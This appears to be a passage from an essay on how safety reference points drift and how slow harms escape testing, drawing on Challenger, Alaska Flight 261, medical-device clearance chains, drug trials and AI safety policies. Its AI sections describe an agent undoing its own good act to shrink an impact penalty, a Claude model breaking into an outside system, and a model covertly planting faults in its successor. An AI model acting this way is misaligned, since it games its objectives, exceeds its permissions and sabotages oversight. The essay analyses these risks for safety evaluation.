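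The sociologist Diane Vaughan described a related process in *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996). NASA's engineers had designed the joints of the space shuttle's booster rockets so that hot gas would not damage the rubber seals. In 1981 they found damage after the shuttle's second flight. They studied it, decided the seals still had enough margin, and kept flying. After that, they treated similar damage as normal, and when they found worse damage, they widened the range they accepted. On an unusually cold morning in January 1986, a joint failed and seven astronauts died.

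Vaughan called this the *normalisation of deviance*. She argued that the engineers had mostly followed the rules and believed the flights were safe. In Rasmussen's model, work drifts towards a fixed boundary. At NASA, people's idea of the boundary also moved, so a fixed limit *R* would have helped only if nobody could redefine it after each flight.

### The jackscrew of Flight 261

On 31 January 2000, Alaska Airlines Flight 261 crashed into the Pacific, killing all 88 people on board. A large screw in the tail, called a jackscrew, turns inside a nut to adjust the angle of the horizontal stabiliser, which controls the aircraft's pitch. The threads of the nut had worn away. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) blamed insufficient lubrication. The NTSB's *Safety Recommendation* (2003) lists how the airline had lengthened the interval between lubrications:

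| Year | Flight hours between lubrications | Increase |
|---|---|---|
| 1987 | 500 | |
| 1988 | 1,000 | 100% |
| 1991 | 1,200 | 20% |
| 1994 | 1,600 | 33% |
| 1996 | about 2,550 | 59% |

The largest single step doubled the interval, but together the four steps made it more than five times as long. One missed lubrication would have left the part without fresh grease for 1,000 hours under the 1987 interval, and for about 5,100 hours by 1996.

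Mechanics could detect wear by measuring the *end play*, the looseness between screw and nut, but the airline also made these checks less frequent. The interval grew from 5,000 flight hours in 1985 to about 6,400 in 1988 and 9,550 in 1996. The last check on the aircraft, in September 1997, produced readings of 0.040 inches, which was the limit, and 0.033 inches. At the expected wear rate of 0.001 inches per 1,000 hours, even the lower reading would have reached the limit after 7,000 hours, well before the next check was due. The nut wore much faster than expected and failed after nearly 9,000 hours. If the airline had followed the manufacturer's recommended interval, it would have had to check the part again at least 1,800 hours before the crash.

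The manufacturer's reference point also moved. Certification documents from 1964 specified lubrication every 300 to 350 hours. The first maintenance plans recommended 600 to 900, and a later revision recommended 3,600. According to the NTSB, those who made the last change didn't consider the original recommendation or consult the design engineers. Alaska Airlines then used the new figure to justify its 1996 extension, which was still well below 3,600 hours. The manufacturer had also changed the limit on end play. The designers expected end play to reach 0.0265 inches over the part's whole life, but when parts wore faster than expected, the manufacturer introduced regular checks, improved the materials and set the limit at 0.040 inches.

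The FAA had accepted these extensions. In 1996, when the airline asked to postpone a whole package of maintenance, it submitted data from five aircraft, and nobody analysed the end-play check separately. The NTSB objected that the airline and the FAA had apparently treated the part's lack of significant maintenance history as a reason to check it less often. A part can be wearing out unnoticed even if nobody has had to repair it.

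The NTSB recommended that if a new aircraft model has substantially the same part as an older one, the FAA should treat a longer maintenance interval on the new model as an extension of the old interval and require engineering evidence for it. This would keep the old interval as a fixed reference point, so a manufacturer couldn't reset the comparison by giving the aircraft a new name.

### A hip implant with 95 ancestors

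Under US medical device law, the reference point for judging a new device can move over time. The 510(k) procedure lets a manufacturer get clearance by showing that its device is *substantially equivalent* to one already on the market, known as the *predicate*. The predicate may itself have gained clearance by comparison with an earlier device, and so on back to devices sold before 1976, when the system began.

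In 2013, Ardaugh, Graves and Redberg traced such a chain in the *New England Journal of Medicine*. *The 510(k) Ancestry of a Metal-on-Metal Hip Implant* (2018) reproduces much of their article. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) cleared the ASR XL, DePuy's metal-on-metal hip implant, in July 2008 without a clinical study. Its chain of predecessors went back more than five decades through 95 devices. About 13% of patients needed another operation within five years, over four times the rate for hip replacements overall. DePuy recalled the implant worldwide in 2010.

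RAPS's *Regulatory 'Loophole' Allowing Unsafe Devices to be Marketed, Say Researchers* (2013) describes a further weakness in the chain. Three features of the ASR XL each resembled a feature of an earlier device, but no earlier device had combined them. As with drugs A and B, approving the parts separately left the combination untested.

Using the devices at the root of the chain as a fixed reference point wouldn't have solved this problem either. These were three metal-on-metal hips that surgeons had long since abandoned because patients so often needed another operation. The ASR XL might well have passed a comparison with them. The useful comparison was with the conventional hips patients could have had instead, or with an absolute limit on the failure rate. UCSF's *A Call to Prevent Unsafe, High-Risk Medical Devices From Reaching Patients* (2013) points out that even a device its maker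 has recalled can serve as a predicate, unless the FDA has removed it from the market or a court has found fault with it.

Long chains are common. *The regulatory ancestral network of surgical meshes* found that meshes cleared from 2013 to 2015 had a median of 33 ancestors, over about seven generations. A short chain can also connect very different devices. *Left to Their Own Devices* describes a test that identifies where a cancer began, which the FDA cleared in 2008 on the basis of software for diagnosing autoimmune disorders. The FDA had cleared that software on the basis of a screening test for illegal drugs.

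AI devices now form chains of their own. In 2024 the FDA cleared 155 machine-learning devices through this procedure, according to *Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration*, and almost two thirds of their main predicates also used AI. The procedure spares makers of minor improvements an expensive trial, and most links in these chains are probably sound, but a doctor learns very little from a device's equivalence to one that nobody has tested.

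### Is drift visible only in hindsight?

Every organisation changes its practices, so after an accident investigators can nearly always find a series of changes leading up to it. Rasmussen similarly points out that people rarely follow instructions to the letter, so it is easy to find someone who broke a rule before an accident. Drift is a useful explanation only if it distinguishes organisations heading for an accident from those that are merely changing.

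Flight 261 gives this objection some support. Alaska Airlines had only the second-longest interval between end-play checks among operators of this family of aircraft. Its lubrication interval was shorter than the one the manufacturer recommended at the time. The FAA's *McDonnell Douglas MD-83* adds that dried residue blocked the passage that should have carried grease to the threads, so more frequent attempts at lubrication might not have helped unless someone had noticed the blockage. Before the crash, the airline's record looked successful. The Seattle Times' *Many airlines lubricated jackscrews more often than Alaska* (2000) quotes the company attributing its longer interval to "demonstrated reliability".

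No one could therefore have predicted from the extensions alone that this aircraft would crash. The NTSB's argument requires only that longer intervals made a missed lubrication more damaging and gave mechanics fewer chances to detect it, which anyone could have worked out in 1996.

Measurements can also reveal a problem before an accident. Hawaiian Airlines removed two successive jackscrew assemblies from the same aircraft because of high end-play readings. The assemblies had worn at about 15 and 8 times the expected rate because grit had got into the grease. The end-play readings worked as a *leading indicator* because they measured the wear itself and had a fixed limit.

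It also has to give a warning in time. At the faster of those two rates, a nut just within the 0.040-inch limit would reach about 0.069 inches by the next check, 2,000 hours later. If mechanics missed that check, it would reach about 0.099 by the following one, past the point (about 0.093) where the threads begin to slide over each other. The NTSB therefore wanted at least two opportunities to catch the wear before it became dangerous, and doubted that the FAA's new 2,000-hour interval was short enough.

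There was also a warning about the hip implant. In September 2008, two months after the FDA cleared it, the Australian joint registry reported a high rate of repeat operations, but the worldwide recall came only in 2010. A registry detects harm after it has happened to the first patients, so it gives early warning only for later ones.

Other indicators have been misleading. Personal injury rates at BP's refineries in the United States were improving before the 2005 explosion at Texas City that killed 15 people. An independent panel later found that the company had wrongly taken these rates as a sign that its processes were safe. Falls and cuts happen often enough to count, but their rate is a poor guide to whether a tank is about to overflow. People can therefore sometimes see drift in advance, but only if they measure the right quantity and compare it with something other than last year's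 value.

### Impact penalties and the falling vase

The choice of reference point also matters when researchers try to stop AI agents from causing side effects. An *impact penalty* lowers an agent's reward according to how much it changes its surroundings:

$$r(s_t,a_t) - \beta\,D(s_{t+1},b_{t+1})$$

Here *r* is the ordinary reward, β sets the strength of the penalty, and *b* is the *baseline*, the state with which the agent's effect is compared. In 2018, Victoria Krakovna and colleagues at DeepMind examined three choices of baseline:

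- **The starting state.** The agent also pays for changes it didn't cause, so it may try to prevent them, for example by stopping people from eating their food.
- **What would have happened if the agent had done nothing since the start.** This removes that problem but can create another. Suppose the agent earns a reward for saving a vase from falling off a conveyor belt. Without the agent the vase would have broken, so after collecting the reward it may put the vase back on the belt to reduce the penalty.
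- **What would happen if the agent did nothing at this step only.** Once the agent has saved the vase, doing nothing leaves it safe, so there is no reason to put it back.

The third, the *stepwise* baseline, is a moving reference point. Suppose an agent knocks a vase off a high balcony, the vase takes three steps to land, and *D* counts only broken vases. At the first step nothing has broken, so there is no penalty. From then on the vase will break whether or not the agent acts, so the comparison shows no difference and the agent is never penalized for breaking it.

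Krakovna and colleagues' fix was to compare two simulated futures, one following the action and one following inaction, with the agent doing nothing further in either. Only the first contains a broken vase, so the agent is penalized when it knocks the vase over. But the simulation can also end too early. If it stops after two steps, while the vase is still falling, the comparison misses the break.

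Even a perfect simulation doesn't prevent drift. Suppose each step earns the agent a reward of 1 and does a little damage, for which the agent receives a penalty of 0.5. The agent will continue indefinitely, like the self-torturer, even if 1,000 steps do far more than 1,000 times the damage of one. If the penalty at each step is instead based on the total distance between the current state and the state that would have resulted if the agent had done nothing since the start, it is 0.5 at the first step, 1 at the second and 1.5 at the third, and it exceeds the reward from the third step on.

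The stepwise baseline also gives the agent no reason to clean up after itself. Once it has left a door open, the open door and the rain that comes in are part of what happens if it does nothing. In 2020, Krakovna and colleagues proposed rewarding the agent for staying able to carry out possible future tasks, but counting only tasks that would also have been possible if it had done nothing from the start. This brings back a fixed reference point, but it depends on predicting well what would have happened if the agent had done nothing. Inaction also isn't always a sensible standard, since a car that does nothing on a motorway will crash.

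### Comparing a model with the one before it

AI developers often assess *marginal risk*, the amount by which a model increases risk above some baseline. Williams and colleagues list possible baselines, including human performance, the models available in 2023, a competitor's model and the company's own previous model. The first two stay roughly fixed, while the others move with every release. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* found that developers' safety policies did not consistently specify which kind they used. It warns that with a moving baseline, each model may look safe while the total risk becomes unacceptable.

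Testing only against the previous model also makes small changes hard to detect. Suppose a model takes a harmful action in 1% of test runs, and each update adds 0.2 percentage points. Testers would need about 43,000 runs of each model to have an 80% chance of detecting one of these increases at the usual 5% significance level. After ten updates the rate is 3%, and fewer than 800 runs of each model would be enough to detect the difference from the original. Testers can therefore detect drift with far fewer runs by comparing against a fixed reference model, provided the developer keeps that model available.

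An old model is a poor reference for abilities it never had. A chatbot that couldn't use a computer never deleted anyone's files, so any agent that can use one will look worse by comparison. For new abilities, a developer needs to set and directly justify an absolute limit, such as at most one deleted file per million tasks.

There is a good argument for judging a model by its marginal risk even when the baseline moves. If a competitor has already released an equally capable model without safeguards, a terrorist can use that one, so strict safeguards on a second model may achieve little. Williams and colleagues reply that this depends on terrorists knowing about the other model, being able to switch to it easily, and gaining nothing from using both. The argument doesn't work for accidents, which increase with the number of users, or for loss of control. If each of two models has a 1% chance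 of escaping human control, having both roughly doubles the risk.

The drift is faster when many developers raise risk at the same time. *Marginal risk is BS* gives the example of ten companies that each raise risk by 1% in a month, which adds up to about 10%. If they continue for a year and the increases compound, the risk more than triples. The post notes that a developer can make any increase look acceptable by dividing it into smaller releases. In *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors*, Williams and colleagues call this kind of build-up a "boiling frog" dynamic and suggest that a regulator or other body may have to monitor the total risk.

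### Anthropic's revised safety policy

The policies that set these limits change too. In its Responsible Scaling Policy, published in September 2023, Anthropic described levels of dangerous capability and the safeguards each would require, and committed to pause if it couldn't put those safeguards in place in time. Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped that commitment and turned some of the stricter safeguards into recommendations for the whole industry.

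In its announcement, Anthropic (2026) gave several reasons. The company had struggled to tell whether a model had crossed a threshold. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, but this didn't prove that they were dangerous, and longer studies took so much time that stronger models were available by the end. Governments had acted slowly. One company might be unable to achieve some of the highest safeguards, such as security against the most capable state hackers. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by Williams and Freund, reports that Anthropic also argued that less careful developers could take the lead if it paused alone. Williams and Freund add that the old policy gave the company a reason not to admit that a model had reached a threshold, because doing so would trigger costly safeguards or a pause.

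Anthropic kept its existing safeguards and promised a public list of safety goals and a risk report every three to six months. Williams and Freund were at first rather negative about the new version but became more positive, because they thought it better to be honest about constraints than to keep commitments that the company wouldn't follow. They still thought that dropping the commitment made Anthropic more likely to release models with unacceptable risks, and that other companies might use the change as an excuse to weaken their own policies.

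Mowshowitz reported in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many outsiders thought Anthropic had broken its commitments. According to Engadget's *Anthropic weakens its safety pledge*, Chris Painter, the director of METR, welcomed the new reports but feared a "frog-boiling" effect.

A large change that a company announces and explains isn't drift in itself, but the earlier history of Anthropic's safety policy looks more like drift. Under the 2023 version, Anthropic could loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless developer about to cause a global catastrophe, and only after consulting governments. From October 2024, it could do so if a competitor was about to pass one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent safeguards. Under version 3.0, Anthropic starts from weaker safeguards and adopts the stronger ones only if other companies do or if it has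 a clear lead.

Williams and Freund say they were less concerned about the loss of the commitment partly because it had always been conditional. That is reasonable when comparing the new version with the one just before it, which already had the broad exception, but the change from the 2023 version is much larger. Anthropic's reasons have to justify the full change from 2023. They may do so, since a policy written then could hardly have anticipated the problems of 2026.

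Smaller changes can be harder to follow. Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* reported that the company had dropped an early promise to define its next safety level before reaching the current one. The main version history didn't mention the change, although a marked-up copy linked from the same page did. Anthropic published three more versions of the policy between 2 April and 26 May 2026, each with a marked-up copy. A marked-up comparison with the 2023 text would let readers see how much the policy has changed without adding up the revisions.

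## Harms that appear after testing has ended

The faulty hip implants began to fail within a few years, soon enough for a registry to report the problem while surgeons were still fitting them. Other harms take decades to appear. *Latency* is the time between an exposure or action and the harm it causes. When the latency is longer than the test, a dangerous product can pass even if nobody makes a mistake.

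### What a test can detect

Suppose *N* people take a new drug that will eventually harm each of them with probability *r*, and a share *F*(T) of those cases appear within *T* years. The expected number of cases in a test lasting *T* years is

$$E = N \times r \times F(T)$$

If cases are independent and *E* is the number expected during the test, the chance of seeing at least one is about 1 − e^(−E). Suppose a drug eventually harms 1% of the people who take it, and 0.5% of those cases appear in the first year. In a one-year test of 1,500 people, *E* is 0.075 and the chance of seeing a case is about 7%. The drug will eventually harm about 15 of the 1,500, but the test will probably end before any of them falls ill.

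For a 95% chance of seeing a case, *E* has to be about 3, which would take 60,000 people in a one-year test. A longer test usually helps more than a larger one, because slow diseases become more frequent as time passes. Suppose the share of cases grows with the cube of time, from 0.5% after one year to 4% after two and 13.5% after three:

| People | Years | Expected cases | Chance of seeing one |
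|---|---|---|---|
| 1,500 | 1 | 0.075 | 7% |
| 3,000 | 1 | 0.15 | 14% |
| 4,500 | 1 | 0.225 | 20% |
| 1,500 | 2 | 0.6 | 45% |
| 1,500 | 3 | 2.025 | 87% |

If the expected number of cases grows with the cube of a test's length, doubling the length multiplies the expected cases by eight, while doubling the number of people only doubles them. If harm appeared at a steady rate from the first day, either change would double the expected cases. If no case could appear in the first five years, a one-year test on everyone alive would find nothing. A company can recruit more people at once, but it can't speed up harm that takes years to appear.

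When a test finds no cases, statisticians often apply the *rule of three*: with 95% confidence, the risk is at most 3/*n*, where *n* is the number of people tested. If the risk were higher than that, a test of this size would find nothing less than 5% of the time. Like a bounded check on a program, the rule covers only the period of the test. A clean result in 1,500 people limits the risk in the first year to 0.2%. If only 0.5% of cases appear that early, the limit on the eventual risk is

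$$\frac{0.002}{0.005} = 40\%$$

A drug that will eventually harm one user in ten would pass this test almost half the time. Testers usually can't even calculate this weaker limit, because they don't know what share of cases will appear in the first year.

The rule of three also works only for harms that hardly ever occur without the drug. If the harm is a heart attack, some patients will have one anyway, so testers have to compare patients on the drug with similar people who aren't taking it.

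### How long drug and chemical tests last

The European Medicines Agency's *ICH Topic E 1 Population Exposure* (1995) covers drugs taken for more than six months for conditions that aren't life-threatening. Regulators in Europe, Japan and the United States agreed that about 1,500 people in total should take such a drug before approval, many of them only briefly. Usually 300 to 600 should take it for six months, and 100 for a year.

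With 100 people instead of 1,500, the chance of seeing a case in the example above falls from 7% to 0.5%. The guideline applies the rule of three to this group. If none of the 100 has a serious reaction, the true risk over one year is probably no more than 3%. For a drug with a million users, 3% is 30,000 people. Under the guideline, trials are also not expected to characterise reactions that affect fewer than one patient in 1,000.

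These numbers rest on evidence that most side effects first appear within a few months. That is probably true of known side effects, but the evidence is likely to undercount late ones, because a doctor will connect a rash with a drug the patient started last week much more readily than a cancer with one from 20 years ago. The guideline states that information about timing is incomplete, and it calls for larger or longer studies if animal tests, related drugs or the way the body handles the drug suggest late harm. This provision helps only with harms somebody already suspects. In one set of 84 medicines for long-term use, about a fifth also fell short of the standard numbers.

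Researchers deal with latency by testing on short-lived animals. The standard cancer study lasts two years in rats, which is most of a rat's life, and 18 months to two years in mice. Each dose group usually has at least 50 animals of each sex. By the rule of three, finding no tumours in 50 animals rules out only risks above about 6%, so researchers give high doses to make rare effects more common. The result then depends on assuming that cancers take proportionally less time to develop in short-lived animals and that high doses are a fair guide to low ones. The first assumption often holds. For example, rats that breathe asbestos dust can develop cancers within two years that take decades to develop in people.

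These studies have gaps of their own. Dosing normally starts after the animals are weaned, so the standard design doesn't cover exposure before birth.

### DES and the next generation

From the 1940s, doctors prescribed diethylstilbestrol (DES), a synthetic oestrogen, to prevent miscarriages. In 1953 William Dieckmann and colleagues in Chicago published a controlled trial of about 1,650 pregnant women, roughly half of whom took the drug. DES didn't prevent miscarriages, but many doctors kept prescribing it.

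Herbst, Ulfelder and Poskanzer (1971), in *Adenocarcinoma of the Vagina*, were the first to link DES with a rare cancer in the daughters of women who had taken it. They studied eight young women with vaginal cancer, seven of whom had a type that doctors had almost never seen at that age. For each patient, they found four other women born in the same hospital at about the same time, and asked all the mothers about their pregnancies. Seven of the eight patients' mothers had taken DES, compared with none of the other 32.

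Eight patients were enough to make coincidence very unlikely. If one mother in 20 had taken DES and it had nothing to do with the cancer, the chance that at least seven of the eight patients' mothers had taken it would be about six in a billion. In a follow-up, Herbst (1972) reported pregnancy histories for 66 patients' mothers, of whom 49 had taken DES or a related drug and nine had taken unidentified drugs.

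A longer trial might still have missed the cancer. According to *The effects in the human of diethylstilbestrol (DES) use during pregnancy* (1987), it affected about one exposed daughter in 1,000, at ages from 7 to 35 and mostly between 14 and 22. The Chicago trial would have produced around 400 exposed daughters, so even if the researchers had followed all of them to age 35, they would have had only about a one in three chance of seeing a case. They would have needed 3,000 daughters for a 95% chance.

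Herbst and colleagues succeeded with so few people because they started with patients who had the disease and looked back for its cause. This method works well when the disease is very rare without the exposure and people can still find out who was exposed. But it can't prevent the first cases. In 1971, the FDA warned against using DES in pregnancy, around 20 years after use of the drug had peaked.

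The delay before the cancer appeared was only part of the problem in this case. The trial measured pregnancy outcomes, but the cancer developed in people who weren't yet born when the trial began. The drug would have met a specification that covers only the patient, however long the trial lasted.

### Rofecoxib and the 18 months

There is strong evidence that rofecoxib, a painkiller that Merck sold as Vioxx, was dangerous. The evidence that the danger appeared late turned out to be weak, although the drug is often cited as an example of such a delay.

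In *Cardiovascular Events Associated with Rofecoxib in a Colorectal Adenoma Chemoprevention Trial*, Bresalier, Sandler and colleagues (2005) reported the results of APPROVe, a trial that tested whether three years of rofecoxib would stop growths in the bowel from coming back. It assigned 1,287 patients to the drug and 1,299 to a placebo. Heart attacks, strokes and other problems caused by blood clots affected 46 patients on rofecoxib and 26 on placebo, or 1.50 and 0.78 per 100 patient-years, so the risk was about 1.9 times as high with rofecoxib. The trial ended in September 2004, about two months early, and Merck withdrew the drug.

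The 2005 article said that the extra risk became apparent only after 18 months, which suggested that short courses were safe. The journal published a correction in 2006. Physician's First Watch (2006) reported that the article had misdescribed the statistical test behind the 18-month claim, and that the journal's own consultant said the data didn't show that shorter courses were safe. Merck stood by the 18-month figure.

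The original analysis had also counted only events that occurred during treatment or within 14 days of the last dose. More patients stopped early on rofecoxib than on placebo (410 against 319), and high blood pressure was one of the more common reasons. If one of these patients had a heart attack a month after stopping, the analysis left it out.

*Cardiovascular events associated with rofecoxib* (2008) obtained at least a year of follow-up after treatment for 84% of patients. It counted heart attacks, strokes and certain deaths together, and found 59 cases in the rofecoxib group and 34 in the placebo group. The ratio between the groups didn't change much over time. The results fit a risk that begins early and continues for a year after the last dose, although the increase during that year could have been due to chance.

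Rofecoxib is probably a better example of a test that was too small than of one that was too short. If 750 people had taken the drug for a year and 750 a placebo, one would expect about 11 events in the drug group and 6 in the placebo group. A harmless drug would produce a result at least that bad about one time in six. When researchers later pooled all 30 of Merck's placebo-controlled trials, with about 20,000 patients, the data available by June 2001, more than three years before the withdrawal, already pointed to a 35% higher risk of death or clotting problems. The result was only just statistically significant, and these researchers knew what to look for. Still, it would have justified a closer look, and finding it required only pooling trials that were each too small to settle the matter.

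### Asbestos

Asbestos is an undisputed example of delayed harm. In 1964 Irving Selikoff and colleagues reported on 632 insulation workers in the New York area who had entered the trade before 1943. By the end of 1962, 45 of them had died of cancer of the lung or its lining, compared with an expected 6.6 among similar men. The result was so clear largely because everyone in the study had started work at least 20 years before it ended.

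Asbestos also causes mesothelioma, a cancer of the lining of the lungs or abdomen that is very rare without it. In 1982 Julian Peto and colleagues found that the death rate from mesothelioma among North American insulation workers grew roughly with the power 3.2 of the time since they first worked with asbestos. The total number of deaths up to a given time then grows with the power 4.2. Of the cases that would appear within 40 years, and leaving aside deaths from other causes, the share that appears within *T* years is

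$$F(T) = \left(\frac{T}{40}\right)^{4.2}$$

This gives 5% after 20 years, 0.3% after ten, and about three in a million after two. If 5% of workers eventually died of the disease, a two-year study would need some 17 million of them for a 95% chance of seeing one death. Doubling the length of the study would increase the expected number of deaths 18-fold. (Nobody should trust the formula to the last digit at two years, since hardly any cases occur so early.)

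Deaths from a slow-acting hazard continue after exposure stops. Britain imported most of its asbestos before 1980 and completed its ban in 1999, but more than 2,000 people there still die of mesothelioma each year. The longer such a harm takes to discover, the more people are exposed to it. If 100,000 people a year begin using a product that eventually kills 1% of them, and it takes 20 years to discover this, the product will eventually kill about 20,000 people even if sales stop immediately.

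### What regulators learn after approval

Regulators find many problems after approval. In *Postmarket Safety Events Among Novel Therapeutics* (2017), Downing, Shah and colleagues followed the 222 new drugs that the FDA approved from 2001 to 2010. Over a median of 11.7 years, 71 (32%) had at least one new safety event: a withdrawal, a new boxed warning (the most prominent kind on a US label) or a public safety notice. Only three were withdrawn for safety reasons. The median time to a drug's first event was 4.2 years after approval.

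*Postmarket Drug Safety−Related Actions* (Doernberg, Wallach and colleagues, 2026) extended the period to 2019 and found such actions for 130 of 560 drugs, or 23%. The share may be lower partly because there was less time to find problems, as the newest of these drugs had been on sale for only about five years. It could grow over longer periods. *From preclinical promise to regulatory reality* cites an older estimate that a drug has a 20% chance of a new boxed warning or a withdrawal over 25 years.

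These figures depend on more than latency. A warning four years after approval might concern a reaction that appears within an hour but affects one patient in 50,000, or one that affects patients whom the trials left out, such as people with kidney disease. Collecting reports and arguing about the label also take up some of the four years. AJMC's *Postmarket Drug Safety Timelines Largely Unchanged After FDA Amendments Act* notes that first actions came later for drugs against rare diseases, which few people take. The detection formula would predict this even if these drugs' side effects appeared as quickly as those of other drugs.

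In 2007 Congress gave the FDA more power to demand studies and label changes after approval. Doernberg and colleagues found no significant overall change in the time to the first action, but among drugs that had an action within five years, the median fell from 3.1 to 1.8 years. This drop is encouraging, but it leaves out the drugs that matter for latency, whose problems took longer to emerge.

### Early markers and staged approval

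A test can be shorter if it looks for a *marker*, a change that appears before the harm and predicts it. The drug load in the dosing example and the looseness of the jackscrew on Flight 261 are both markers. A marker helps because it can be common even when the harm is rare. If a change in the blood appears within a year in 20% of people who take a drug and in 1% of those who don't, a trial with 100 people in each group will almost certainly detect it.

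In APPROVe, the groups differed in heart failure and related problems after about five months, and raised blood pressure appeared in the first weeks. Neither finding showed that heart attacks would follow, but both were reasons to look for them. Many of the cancer patients whose mothers had taken DES also had adenosis, a growth of glandular tissue in the vagina, where it doesn't normally occur. Adenosis helped doctors decide whom to examine, but most women who had it never got cancer, and doctors could find it only many years after the mothers took the drug.

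Markers can also mislead. In the late 1980s doctors gave drugs that suppress irregular heartbeats to people who had survived a heart attack, because irregular beats predict sudden death. The drugs suppressed the beats, but in a trial called CAST, 63 of 755 patients taking one of two such drugs died, compared with 26 of 743 on placebo. Britain introduced asbestos dust controls in 1931 to prevent scarring of the lungs, which appears earlier than the cancers asbestos causes. Dust levels that seemed acceptable for scarring still caused mesothelioma, one of those cancers.

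Another remedy is to approve a drug in stages, with a small group of users first and more as evidence accumulates. If the drug causes delayed harm, fewer people will have taken it by the time someone discovers the danger. US *accelerated approval* lets a drug for a serious illness onto the market based on a marker of benefit, usually with a duty to confirm the benefit later, but it doesn't necessarily keep the number of users small.

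*Postmarket Safety Actions for Novel Oncology Drugs Granted FDA’s Accelerated Approval* found later safety actions for 36 of 52 cancer drugs approved this way, or 69%, after a median of 2.2 years. This rate isn't directly comparable to the 23% for drugs in general, because it includes ordinary new warnings, which the lower figure leaves out. Boxed warnings, safety notices and withdrawals together affected at most 12 of the 52, which is also 23%. However, *Regulatory challenges and current policy for cardiotoxicity detection in oncology drug development* does suggest a difference, reporting 0.94 safety-related label changes a year for drugs approved by faster routes, against 0.68 for other drugs.

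### Registries and the duty to follow up

If late harms can't be found before approval, drugs have to be studied afterwards. *Postmarketing commitments for novel drugs and biologics* reports that the makers of 97 of the 110 new drugs the FDA approved from 2009 to 2012 had to carry out at least one study after approval. But these studies don't always get done. In 2017 Steven Woloshin and colleagues looked at 614 follow-up studies dating from 2009 and 2010. After five or six years, companies had completed a little over half and had not started a fifth of them.

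Incentives partly explain why companies delay safety studies after approval. Before approval, a company can't sell the drug until it finishes the trials. After approval, it is already selling the drug, and the study can only confirm that the drug is as safe as people think or show that it isn't. If approvals had to be renewed, the drug would leave the market unless the company finished the study in time. But regulators are reluctant to withdraw a drug because a study is late, since patients who depend on the drug would suffer.

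The design of a follow-up study also determines which harms it can find. *Analysis of Mandatory Post‐Marketing Surveillance Studies Supports Revised Regulatory Requirements in Korea* describes studies that recorded side effects in people taking a drug but had no comparison group. Such a study could have detected a few cases of a nearly unknown cancer in young women. It would probably have missed the heart attacks caused by rofecoxib, because a doctor has no particular reason to blame a painkiller when a 60-year-old patient has a heart attack.

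Registries, which record what happens to people with a certain exposure or disease, can run for much longer than a trial. The FDA's *CDER Postmarketing Studies that Used Real-World Evidence* lists one for Elelyso, a drug for a rare inherited disease. That registry covers pregnancies and the health of infants whose mothers take the drug while breastfeeding. The FDA updated the drug's label in December 2025, 13 years after approval. A registry like this comes much closer to the kind of study needed to detect the harms of DES, though it would have to follow the children into adulthood to detect a similar cancer.

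### The cost of waiting

Longer tests would catch more late harms, but people who need the drug would have to wait longer for it. In 1986 researchers stopped a trial of the AIDS drug AZT early because 19 of the 137 patients on placebo had died, compared with one of the 145 on the drug. Waiting for several years of safety data would have been indefensible. Partly for this reason, the standard numbers of patients apply only to drugs for conditions that don't threaten life.

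In less extreme cases the detection formula helps to show what a delay buys. Suppose a new drug would prevent 1,000 deaths a year among 100,000 new users, and there is a one in ten chance that it carries the slow 1% risk from the first example. Regulators could require one more year of testing on 1,500 people. That costs 1,000 lives. It also spares 100,000 people a year's exposure, which prevents 100 late cases on average. The chance that the test reveals the danger is 10% × 7%, or about 0.7%. Even if every late case is fatal, the delay pays off on average only if each discovery saves

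$$\frac{1{,}000 - 100}{0.0072} = 125{,}000$$

lives. For a harm this slow, it makes more sense to approve the drug and follow its users than to hold it back for a year. The answer would be different if the drug were for hay fever, or if a marker made the test ten times as sensitive.

### Thirty days, or ninety

The periods now under discussion for AI models are much shorter. The White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), an executive order of 2 June, set up a voluntary arrangement for developers to give the US government access to certain models for up to 30 days before releasing them to "other trusted partners". An earlier plan would have allowed 90 days, according to Mondaq's *New executive order sets voluntary framework for AI oversight and cybersecurity*. The order covers models with advanced abilities in hacking and computer defence, and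 it cannot be read as creating a licence requirement.

Thirty days may be enough for that purpose. A model's ability to break into a network doesn't take years to develop after training ends, and testers can start measuring it on the first day. They may still underestimate it, because people often find better ways to use a model later.

Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, quoted in Lifland (2026), *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, suggests that developers wait before using a significantly more capable model to improve future ones. The wait would be perhaps 60 to 90 days at first, and a government agency could extend it. Anthropic has adopted a 14-day wait as an experiment. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, considers this hopelessly short.

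This wait is mainly meant to limit how fast AI improves AI. Amodei's outline covers testing separately, through risk assessments, outside tests and evaluators inside the companies. But the wait also gives people time to notice problems, and any delay it causes gives them more. In *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, Gould and Bostock (2026) estimate that a 60-day wait would delay superintelligence by about four months and a 14-day wait by 37 days. The delay is modest because researchers would keep using the previous model, which is only slightly weaker. Lifland similarly estimates that a wait of 60 to 90 days would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months and the automation of nearly all office work by three and a half to five months. Both sets of estimates rely on the same group's model of AI progress, so their agreement is weak evidence.

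Suppose a harm takes a year to appear on average, with the same chance each day until it does. About 4% of cases would appear within 14 days, 8% within 30 and 22% within 90. If the harm never appears in the first six months, all three figures are zero.

### Slow harms that a short test can find

Some AI harms take a long time to appear only because they need many steps, and testers can make these appear sooner. For example, 10,000 copies of a model running at once, each doing one task an hour, complete 7.2 million tasks in 30 days. If no task fails, then by the rule of three the failure rate on similar tasks is probably no higher than about one in 2.4 million. Testers can also set the clock forward, or give an agent a simulated year of email in an afternoon. An agent whose behaviour deteriorates after 5,000 steps should be easy to catch this way.

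A simulation can't speed up people's reactions unless someone already knows how they will react. If junior programmers stop learning to find errors because an AI system does it for them, the shortage of senior programmers might become serious in ten years. A hidden flaw in AI-written code may do no damage until an attacker finds it. Even an event that has already happened can stay hidden for longer than a testing period. Anthropic, for example, took about seven months to discover that a Claude model had broken into an outside system.

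During the waiting period, people can observe the new model in every use except the one the wait is meant to guard against, which is helping to train its successor. If the model would introduce subtle faults into its successor, it could do so only after the wait ends, and the faults might not show until the successor is in use months later. Developers could test for this by having the model help train a small model that they never release, but whether the rules would permit that depends on their wording.

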